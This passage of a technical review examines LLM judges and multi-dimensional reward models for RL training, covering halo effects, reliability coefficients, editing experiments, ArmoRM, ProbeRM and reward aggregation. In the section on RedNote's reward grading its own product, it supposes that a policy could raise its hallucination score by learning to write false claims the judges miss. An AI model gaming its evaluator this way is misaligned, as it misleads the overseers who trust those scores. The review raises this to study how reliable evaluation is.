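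Xu and colleagues then asked whether judges reached correct verdicts for the right reason. They had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and identify the criterion that decided each verdict. Requiring the right criterion as well as the right verdict lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average, mostly on completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, and an explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. But if the finding is roughly right, a judge can agree with experts about which answer is more complete while basing its verdict on something other than completeness.

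Extra computation during judging didn't help much. A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten verdicts from one judge didn't help much either. Showing a judge relevant examples may work better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a judge that sees other models' answers to the same source, with human notes on which parts are hallucinated. On a set of texts written from structured data, this raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faithful and on hallucinated answers, so a judge that passes every answer scores only 50%.) But the method needs human notes for every source, which a search engine can't collect for each new query.

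Judges also have difficulty with multi-turn conversations. *CompliBench* (2026) tests whether judges detect when a dialogue system breaks its guidelines. No reward model got more than 38% of conversations right in any domain. Two recognised about 85% to 93% of compliant turns but only about 40% to 55% of violations. Both were given each assistant turn alone, so missing history may explain part of the shortfall. RedNote's judge was 94.2% accurate on conflicts with earlier turns, but it was given the history and had a much narrower task.

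Few tests combine the two kinds of context. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a way to generate such tests by writing multi-turn conversations based on outside documents and inserting known errors. These tests would be closer to what RedNote's judges do when a user asks how often to water the plant.

### When one impression affects every score

Even if each score agrees well with expert ratings, the scores may not be separate measurements. The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences their ratings of particular qualities. A judge impressed by an answer's tidy layout might also score its grounding too high.

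Researchers test for halo by looking at residual correlation, because raw scores can correlate without it. People who argue well often also write grammatically, so even a perfect rater's scores for argument and grammar would rise and fall together. To calculate the residuals, researchers fit a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the difficulty of the criterion and the rater's severity, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and a judge gives 160 for both. Both residuals are +40. If the residuals for the two criteria are positively correlated across many essays, something beyond overall quality links them, and halo is a likely cause.

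Another approach, factor analysis, looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. A score's loading on a factor measures how closely the two move together. If grounding and clarity scores load on separate factors, the judge distinguishes the two dimensions. If both load heavily on one factor, the scores are nearly duplicates and lack what psychologists call discriminant validity.

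In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four LLM judges compared models' answers with a reference model's on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and gave an overall verdict. Their rank correlations were mostly above 0.93 between criteria, and the factor loadings showed little separation between the criteria. On these figures, an engineer would learn almost as much from one criterion as from all five.

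Some of that correlation is probably genuine, because the models behind the 0.93 figure range from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much better model will be better at nearly everything. The judges' prompt also encourages overlap, since it mentions under both correctness and conciseness that short answers typically score higher. These scores didn't separate the five qualities in this test, but LLM judges may still be able to do so.

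Feuer and colleagues also measured how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's own overall verdict, allowing for different weights and interactions between criteria. The scores left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a much smaller relative of the model RedNote uses. Without written reasoning, the latter figure rose to about 90%. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, because the researchers recorded verdicts their software couldn't extract as ties. Between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts couldn't be extracted, depending on the setting.

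This is a serious problem for implicit aggregation, in which the judge itself gives the overall score. RedNote's formula avoids it but doesn't protect against the halo effect. If one good impression raises ten behavioural scores, the weighted average counts that impression ten times. Wu and colleagues don't publish the correlations between their dimensions, so readers can't tell how many separate qualities the 20 scores capture.

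### Do LLM judges show more halo than people?

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese school essays on five official criteria. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. The judges' residual correlation averaged 0.264, compared with 0.148 for trained human raters. The gap of 0.116 narrowly exceeded the registered threshold of 0.10 for a meaningful difference.

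But the human raters had scored different essays, in English, on different criteria. So Sunkavalli had LLM judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the human and LLM scores together.

| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

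In the second comparison, the direction reversed, and no LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. The human raters' figures also changed, even though their scores were the same ones that had given residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed without the LLM judges. A residual correlation therefore means little outside the analysis that produced it. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and discloses that the second comparison was not part of the registered plan and was made after the first result was known.

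If people are as prone to the halo effect as LLM judges, agreement with experts is a weaker safeguard against it than it seems. For example, if RedNote's experts tend to pass answers on grounding because they are well organised, a judge calibrated on their labels could learn to do the same, and this would raise its accuracy on the test set.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

A simple remedy is to give the judge one criterion per call, so that it doesn't assess grounding right after giving a favorable verdict on layout. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on the Portuguese essays. The residual correlation fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Noisier scores could also lower the correlation, so the finding would be more convincing with evidence that each separate score had become more accurate.

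The evidence is mixed on whether scoring criteria together makes their scores overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They ran the judges with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric at once, and this choice changed individual figures but not the main conclusions about accuracy, cost or shared errors. Feuer and colleagues also found that scoring criteria separately changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely intact. They take this to mean that scoring everything together didn't cause the overlap. However, a stable ranking of models doesn't rule out a halo effect within individual answers, which is more relevant to an engineer trying to diagnose a single answer.

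This evidence more strongly supports using separate calls to make the vector more informative than to make the verdicts more accurate. Separate calls cost more, though Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises far less than the number of requests.

LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using different models for different dimensions. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports 2.17 times as much disagreement across model families as within them, so a second family adds some variety, but mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result.

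### Why a reliability coefficient says little about the judge

Developers sometimes describe a judge with a single reliability coefficient from classical test theory, the traditional statistics of school and psychological tests. Such coefficients are attractive because they need no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows what can go wrong with the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no test rank the people who take it. For K items with an average correlation of ρ̄ between them, its standardised form is

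$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

Zhu wrote 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, and controlled which items each answer contained, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the judge. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that never made a mistake would get practically the same figure, so a KR-20 of 0.52 doesn't show that the judge's reliability is mediocre.

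The coefficient depends heavily on which answers are judged. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. Halo can also raise it. If a judge formed one impression of each answer and copied it to all ten items, ρ̄ and the coefficient would both be 1, even though the ten scores would reflect a single judgment.

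The dependence on variety matters for training because GRPO compares answers that one model wrote to one query, and these usually differ much less than answers from different models or from people. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that the task is much harder when there is less variety. When the comparison covered only ten leading models, differences between the models accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four test sets. RedNote's AUC of 86.5% comes from pairs that mix several model versions with human writing, so it may overstate how well the reward ranks 16 answers from a single model.

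Repeating a judgment doesn't solve the problem either. Sunkavalli found that nine of the 12 judges gave dependable scores in a single run and the other three needed only two runs, but their scores could be consistently wrong. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. In GRPO, a judge that lowers every behavioural score by the same amount does little harm, because the advantage depends on differences within the group. Severity matters more for constraints, where a strict judge can turn a doubtful pass into a 0.

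### False accepts and false rejects

Because Zhu had correct labels, the study could report how often the judge made each kind of error. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer (false accepts) and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present (false rejects). Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. With these figures, which can't be read from KR-20 or the overall accuracy of 95%, a developer can rewrite those five items and expect the judge to be too lenient on the rest.

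Small changes to a judge can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether 600 answers were accurate. The judge's design rarely affected its accuracy, but more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

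Sunkavalli's essays show a similar tradeoff. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays were passed by people but failed by one severe judge. Correcting the judge's average bias with 100 human-scored essays cut this share to 10%, but raised the share of essays it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

Wu and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unknown whether their judges' errors were mostly false positives or false negatives. For Claim Hallucination, accuracy was 91.9%. Suppose half of the test answers contained a hallucination, and the judge then scores 1,000 live answers, 50 of which contain one. The table shows how its results could differ at the same test accuracy, depending on which type of error it makes.

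| Errors in the test | Hallucinated answers missed, of 50 | Sound answers wrongly failed, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| All false accepts | 8 | 0 |
| Evenly split | 4 | 77 |
| All false rejects | 0 | 154 |

In the first case, an engineer who finds a 0 for Claim Hallucination in the log can be sure that the answer has a false claim. In the last case, only about one such 0 in four is correct, so training lowers the reward of about three accurate answers for every one that has a false claim.

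## Editing experiments: whether each score responds to the quality it names

If clear answers also tend to be accurate, a judge that responds only to clarity will often give accuracy scores that match those of experts. An editing experiment can separate such qualities. Researchers damage one quality of an answer, leave the rest unchanged and check which scores fall.

Suppose an answer correctly says that a fungus causes anthracnose. Changing "fungus" to "bacterium" should lower its grounding score but not its clarity score. Jumbling the original answer's sentences should lower its clarity score but not its grounding score. A table of results from several such edits has a row for each edit and a column for each score. Ideally, each score changes only when an edit damages the quality it names.

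Most rule-based checks pass this test by construction. For example, a pattern that matches stray formatting symbols can't respond to a change of fact, although an LLM judge scoring formatting might.

Changing only one quality of a response is difficult. For example, if shuffling the sentences leaves "it" referring to the wrong noun, a true claim may become false. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on edits meant to change a single quality. It treats perfectly isolated edits as intractable and uses approximations written by a language model.

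### Scores that fall together

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran an early version of the test on 1,000 texts, including summaries. GPT-4 damaged each text in 18 ways. For example, one summary says that Brian considers other brands better than Apple, and in an edited version he says Apple is the best. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 scored the edited texts on 11 criteria.

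The table shows how far three of the scores fell, on a five-point scale.

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

When a text was edited to contradict its source, its grammar score fell by almost three points, although its grammar was fine. Reordering the sentences barely lowered any score, even the one for coherence. GPT-4 as the judge detected the intended damage more reliably, but it also lowered unrelated scores more. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion improved the results slightly and inconsistently.

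Both judges are now very old, so we can infer little about current judges from these figures. But the experiment shows separately whether a score reacts to the wrong quality and whether it fails to react to the one it names. An agreement figure combines these two faults.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* sets out two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the quality in question, and must change when an edit changes what the correct verdict would be. If J(x) is the verdict on text x and J(Tx) the verdict after edit T, the two measures are

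$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \ \text{for harmless edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \ne J(Tx)] \ \text{for edits that matter}$$

Neither S nor R means much alone, since a judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

The researchers ran this test on a score for whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a document says that a fungicide "may slow anthracnose in the succulent Peach Egg." Changing "the succulent Peach Egg" to "all succulents" widens the claim, and changing "may slow" to "stops" strengthens it. Harmless edits changed only the formatting, the order of clauses or the level of formality.

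Three annotators compared the two sentences in each of 478 pairs, without knowing which was the original, to judge whether one claimed more than the other. The researchers kept 246 pairs in which the edited sentence claimed more and 96 in which it didn't. They dropped two kinds of "harmless" edit that lengthened the sentence, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the longer version claimed more.

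Seven LLM judges then graded the sentences. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off, set so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

| Judge | Harmless edit, verdict unchanged | Wider claim, verdict changed | Stronger claim, verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
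| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average | 94.5% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

Across both kinds of meaningful edit, the average R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two changes in three. They caught the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21.0%. An answer that turns "may slow" into "stops" can still name the right fungicide and cite the right document, so a grounding judge with this weakness would often pass it. The seven judges are relatively small or cheap models, so the strongest current models might do better.

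GRPO would use the grades themselves, so a difference too small to change the verdict could still affect training. But small differences may be noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time when asked again.

The paper also offers a reason why agreement studies hadn't exposed this weakness. The scorers that reproduced so many public labels saw only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. They picked the preferred answer in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Chance is 50%. (A fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually and so has no comparable figure.)

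Such clues are hard to remove, as RewardBench shows. It limits the length of the preferred answers to keep judges from scoring well by favoring long ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of pairs. A judge that scores 90% on RewardBench must be using more than surface form, but the score doesn't show how much more.

### ArmoRM: nineteen scores in one pass

The judges discussed so far assess criteria by writing out verdicts or scores. A reward model can instead produce the whole vector of scores at once. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token of a text. A head is a small learned function that turns those numbers into a score, for instance by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Many heads can use the same hidden state, so an extra dimension adds almost no computation.

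Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, the preference model inside RewardAgent. They trained 19 linear heads on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model whose weights they kept fixed. The heads predict ratings from eight datasets for qualities such as correctness, honesty, safety and code readability. Two heads predict helpfulness, one trained on ratings by 200 human annotators and the other on ratings by GPT-4, which followed a different rubric. If the two scores disagree, an engineer has to know where each came from to interpret them.

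A small neural network reads the prompt and chooses the weights for that prompt:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

Here the r_i are the 19 scores and the g_i(x) are their weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The weights depend only on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. Every answer in a GRPO group would get the same weights. An engineer can log them but can't see why the network produced them.

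The developers added the subtraction because most of the scores rose with verbosity. They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The "correctness" figure in the sum is therefore no longer the predicted correctness rating, so a useful log would include both the predicted rating and the corrected score.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-number reward model it was built on. The 89.0 is for the combined reward, so it doesn't show whether the honesty head responds to honesty.

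### What reward-lens found inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways to rank the importance of ArmoRM's components in producing its rewards. The model has 64 main components, two in each of its 32 layers. Attribution measures how much each component adds directly to the reward. Patching swaps a component's output on one answer for its output on another and measures how much the reward changes, so it tests the component's causal effect.

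The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of −0.027, though this came from just one pair of answers for each of three qualities. Breaking a reward down into an exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee finding what caused it. Engineers can trace ArmoRM's reward to 19 scores, but tracing a score to the part of the model responsible is much harder.

Nadaf also listed the ten components with the largest attributions for each of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Any two of ArmoRM's lists shared six to eight components. For Skywork, a reward model that outputs a single score, any two lists shared nine or ten. ArmoRM may therefore handle different qualities in partly different components, but the lists rely on attribution, which the patching test showed to be a poor guide to causal effect.

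The internal directions for the four qualities also overlapped. Their cosine similarities, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95. In Nadaf's probes, which used only two pairs of answers each, ArmoRM gave higher rewards to confident wording and heavier formatting. With so few pairs, these results are more a reason to run a larger test than evidence of a bias.

### From written criteria to five heads

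The meaning of ArmoRM's heads depends on what the raters in eight datasets had in mind. Two later designs start from written criteria instead. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a small, frozen model the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and train a head to predict whether GPT-4o would say that the answer meets the criterion.

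On science questions, the head agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the same small model did when asked to write a verdict. Macro-F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight, was 0.835 with the head and 0.443 with written verdicts. As a GRPO reward, the head raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final scores, but in a blind comparison people also preferred the trained policy to the original on 72 of 100 questions.

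Heads on larger models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often, but the policies trained with them were worse, scoring 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that these heads gave rewards near the limit to too many answers, so GRPO had little difference between rewards to learn from.

Their design needs a separate pass for each criterion. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* needs only one pass per answer, because its criteria are fixed before training and aren't part of the input. To create the criteria, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) began with 70 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a rubric for each pair. A smaller model then used the rubric to pick the better answer without seeing the human choice. If it picked the wrong one, GPT-6.1 Sol revised the rubric and the smaller model tried again, up to ten times.

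This produced 68 working rubrics. A selection procedure reduced them to 29 by keeping those that added most to the variety of the set. GPT-6.1 Sol then generalised these into 25 criteria, five for each of five dimensions:

- Accuracy covers factual correctness and consistency with any evidence supplied.
- Compliance covers explicit instructions, including those on length and format.
- Clarity covers structure, wording and conciseness.
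- Coverage covers completeness and useful detail.
- Fidelity covers tone, role and the setting given in the prompt.

Two "teacher" judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, rated 20,000 answers from 1 to 5 on each dimension. A smaller model was then trained to reproduce the average of their ratings, which is a form of distillation.

The small model was Qwen3, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first trained it as an ordinary single-number reward model on 95,017 preference pairs and then froze it. They took hidden states from six layers, both at the end of the answer and averaged over its tokens, and joined them into one long list z (30,720 numbers for the smaller version). Each dimension k has its own linear head, or probe:

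$$s_k = 1 + 4\,\sigma(w_k^\top z + b_k), \qquad R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k$$

The function σ keeps every score between 1 and 5, and the reward is the average of the five scores. This makes the last step easy to trace, but it also means that high scores can fully offset a low one. An answer with 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 4.2, more than an answer with 4 throughout.

### Damaging 200 answers in five ways

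To test the heads, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek 4.1 Flash rewrite each of 200 good answers five times, damaging a different dimension each time. Human reviewers then corrected the edits so that each mainly damaged the intended dimension. The table shows the average fall in the smaller model's scores. The last column, calculated from the other five, shows the fall in the reward.

| Damaged dimension | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity | Reward |
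|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.153** | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | **0.633** | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.403 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | **0.929** | 0.673 | 0.578 | 0.734 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | **0.140** | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | **0.174** | 0.128 |

In every row, the score for the damaged dimension fell the most, so the heads don't all measure the same thing. That score fell for at least 175 of the 200 answers in each set, and for all 200 when the edit damaged clarity or fidelity.

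But an engineer reading a log has to work back from a low score to its cause, which means reading down the columns. Every score fell most when the edit damaged clarity. The accuracy score fell by 0.630 for unclear answers and by only 0.153 for inaccurate ones, so a low accuracy score could easily mean that the answer is badly written.

Some of this overlap may be legitimate. The compliance criteria mention structure and formatting, so an edit that jumbles an answer can also break an instruction. It's harder to explain why making an answer unclear lowered its accuracy score four times as much as making it inaccurate. The edits may have differed in severity, since changing a fact can take a single word while making an answer unclear may mean rewriting all of it. The teachers may also have shown a halo effect, rating unclear answers as less accurate, and the heads would have learned this from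 their ratings.

For training, the size of the fall matters as well as its direction. Damaging accuracy lowered the average accuracy score only from 3.80 to 3.65, which an engineer would probably not read as a failure. It lowered the reward by 0.10, while damaging clarity lowered it by 0.73. These averages suggest that training would favour a clear answer that wrongly blamed bacteria for anthracnose over a muddled one that correctly blamed a fungus, if both were in the same GRPO group.

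The test also had no harmless rewrites, so it measures something like R but not S. All 25 averages fell, which may partly reflect a preference for the original wording over DeepSeek's. Rewrites that damaged nothing would show how much of the 0.153 was due to accuracy.

A second analysis gives the heads somewhat more support. Using 1,200 other answers, Wang and colleagues removed from each head's score the part that the other four scores could predict, and did the same with the teachers' ratings. The remainder of each score correlated most strongly with the remainder of the matching rating, at 0.59 to 0.79, so the heads learned distinctions that the teachers made. The evaluation doesn't show whether experts would make the same distinctions, because its human labels cover only which answer was better overall.

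### Five scores or one, and the time they take

Predicting five scores instead of one could make the overall ranking worse. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a single head on the average of the teachers' five ratings, using the same frozen model and hidden states. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks that measure how well reward models rank answers.

| Reward model | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
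|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single-number model, before the heads | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| One head, trained on the average rating | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Five heads, averaged | 66.02% | 68.06% |

Using five scores did not worsen the ranking and may have improved it slightly for the larger model. The single head already achieved most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model, so the teachers' ratings probably mattered more than splitting them into dimensions. The main reason to use five heads is what an engineer can learn from their scores.

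For one of the benchmarks, school subject teachers chose the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs from educational applications. The larger ProbeRM agreed with the teachers on 64.4% of pairs. GLM 5.3 Flash, the best general-purpose LLM judge in the comparison, agreed on 60.1%.

The speed gain is much larger. ProbeRM scored all four benchmarks in 1,351 seconds with the smaller model and 1,997 with the larger one. AutoRubric, which uses models of the same sizes to apply a written rubric, took 17.5 and 20.7 times as long. Ordinary single-number reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 1,626 to 1,806 seconds, so the larger ProbeRM was slightly slower. A model like ProbeRM would need 16 passes for RedNote's 16 answers per query, however many dimensions it scored, instead of up to 288 calls to a judge.

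### What the distilled scores leave out

ProbeRM returns five scores without explaining them. An LLM judge that fails the bacterial answer can quote the false claim and cite the document that contradicts it, so an engineer can check whether the claim is false. With only an accuracy score of 2.1, the engineer would have to find the error by rereading the whole answer or sending it to a judge that explains its verdict.

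The heads also estimate things that code could determine. For example, ProbeRM's compliance head has to infer from hidden states whether an answer kept to a word limit. A developer could add rule-based checks beside the heads, but the published reward has none. Changing a criterion in ProbeRM also takes more work than editing an LLM judge's prompt, because the teachers would have to rate answers again and the heads would need retraining. GPT-6.1 Sol is available only as a hosted service, so a later version might not give the same ratings.

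ProbeRM can also lose evidence when the input is long. It reads at most 4,096 tokens, including the prompt, any documents and the answer. If the input is longer, it keeps the first 512 tokens and the last 3,584 and drops the middle. For example, if the input consists of a query, ten retrieved documents and a 584-token answer, in that order, and totals 10,000 tokens, ProbeRM would drop 5,904 tokens, nearly all of them evidence, and keep only the last 3,000 tokens of the documents.

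If document 2, which says that anthracnose is fungal, was in the missing part, the accuracy head couldn't compare the answer with it. It would still return a score between 1 and 5, and that score would look the same in the log as one based on all ten documents. A developer could raise the limit, which would take more memory and time, or at least record which inputs the system had cut.

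## Training experiments that vary how the scores are combined

Rating studies and editing experiments test scores on existing answers. In training, the policy changes in response to its reward, so a scoring weakness that rarely affects existing answers can come to affect many new ones. Researchers can test an aggregation formula by training several policies on the same criteria and changing only how the reward combines the scores. Three studies come close to this design, and in all three a plain weighted sum did worse than an alternative on the main measures.

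### RedNote's weighted sum and its gate

Wu and colleagues trained five policies from one starting model. They trained three with GRPO, each with a different reward: the score from GenRM (the reasoning judge that did worse than RedNote's judges in the rating tests), a weighted sum of RedNote's scores, and the same scores combined through the gate. They trained the other two with simpler methods, rejection sampling and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each query and then learns to imitate the highest-scoring ones. DPO trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

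The table shows the average score in each group of dimensions. Basic quality, hallucination and format are the bottom-line constraints.

| Training | Query | Evidence | Basic quality | Hallucination | Format | Richness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.917 | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.970 | 0.922 | 0.794 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.972 | 0.588 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.895 |
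| DPO | 0.954 | 0.612 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.861 |
| GRPO, GenRM | 0.963 | 0.598 | 0.987 | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.845 |
| GRPO, weighted sum | 0.964 | 0.586 | 0.991 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.860 |
| GRPO, gate | 0.996 | 0.709 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.910 |

The gate beat the weighted sum in every group except basic quality, where it scored 0.988 against 0.991. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "seesaw effect", in which the weighted sum improves the behavioural scores at the expense of the constraints. The final averages don't show this effect. The policy trained on the weighted sum finished above the starting model on all three groups of constraints, although only barely on format, and its gains on them were smaller overall than the gate's. The only policy to finish below the starting model on a constraint group was the one trained on GenRM's scores,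 on format.

The evidence for the claimed trade-off is therefore how the scores changed during training. Wu and colleagues report that constraint scores in the weighted-sum run occasionally fell in exchange for small gains in usefulness, while in the gated run the constraints were met first and richness improved afterwards. Such temporary dips are compatible with the final averages, and an average over four hallucination scores could also hide a fall in one of them. But the trade-off they describe most specifically is between richness and conciseness. Both are behavioural objectives, which the gated formula still combines with a weighted mean, so the gate doesn't directly stop a gain in one from offsetting a loss in the other.

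The biggest gain, in the evidence score, is hard to explain. The weighted sum barely changed this score, while the gate raised it to 0.709, even though evidence is a behavioural objective and not one of the constraints that the gate protects. If every answer in a group fully satisfies all nine constraints, the gate equals 1 and the constraint part of the weighted sum is the same for every answer. GRPO's normalisation removes any remaining difference in level and scale between the two formulas, so with the same behavioural weights they give identical advantages. They can differ only in groups where at least one answer falls short on a constraint.

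One possible explanation is that choosing better documents helps the policy avoid false claims, so a heavier penalty for false claims also improves its choice of documents. Another is that the two runs weighted the dimensions differently. Unlike the gated formula, the weighted sum needs weights for the nine constraints, and Wu and colleagues don't publish them. A sum with more weight on truth might have closed part of the gap.

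### A reward system that grades its own product

RedNote's reward system produced every score in the table, so two of the policies were trained on the same scores used to evaluate them. This makes the comparison with GenRM unfair, because the GenRM policy learned from a different judge. The comparison between the gate and the weighted sum is fairer, since both policies learned from the same 20 scores, but it can still mislead. RedNote's two hallucination judges were wrong on 7% to 8% of their test examples, and a policy could raise its hallucination score by learning to write the kind of false claim they miss. The gate's lead of 0.012 could therefore come from making fewer false claims or from making ones the judges are less likely to catch.

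Wu and colleagues added a blind comparison by human experts as an outside check. They sampled 1,000 queries from the test set and showed the experts SearchLLM's answer beside a baseline's. The experts considered factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic, and preferred SearchLLM's answer significantly more often.

This is much better evidence that training improved the answers, and it covers safety, which the reward doesn't measure. It is weaker evidence about the formula, because wins over the starting model show only that training helped. To show that the gate helped, the trained policy would have to beat the weighted-sum policy. An overall win also doesn't show which quality improved. The experts might prefer an answer because it is tidier and gets to the point sooner, even if it contains as many false claims as the other. RedNote's annotation tool already collects separate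 verdicts on the constraints, so its experts could count false claims in answers from both policies.

### Letting the judge merge the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit aggregation in training. The training data had about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

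Under explicit aggregation, the judge (GPT-4o mini) gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Code then computed a weighted average, with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding pitfalls. Under implicit aggregation, the same judge read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question for GRPO.

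The table shows results on HealthBench-1k, a set of health questions with grading criteria, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.082 | 30.3% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 0.249 | 34.1% |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.256 | 33.3% |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 30.3% |
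| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.311 | 38.6% |
| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 36.6% |

Implicit aggregation did better with both sets of rubrics. The science results are less certain, because the standard deviation of accuracy between repeated runs was as high as five percentage points. In the conference version, Gunjal and colleagues report that their best method improved on direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. In the first version, the figures were 28% and 13%.

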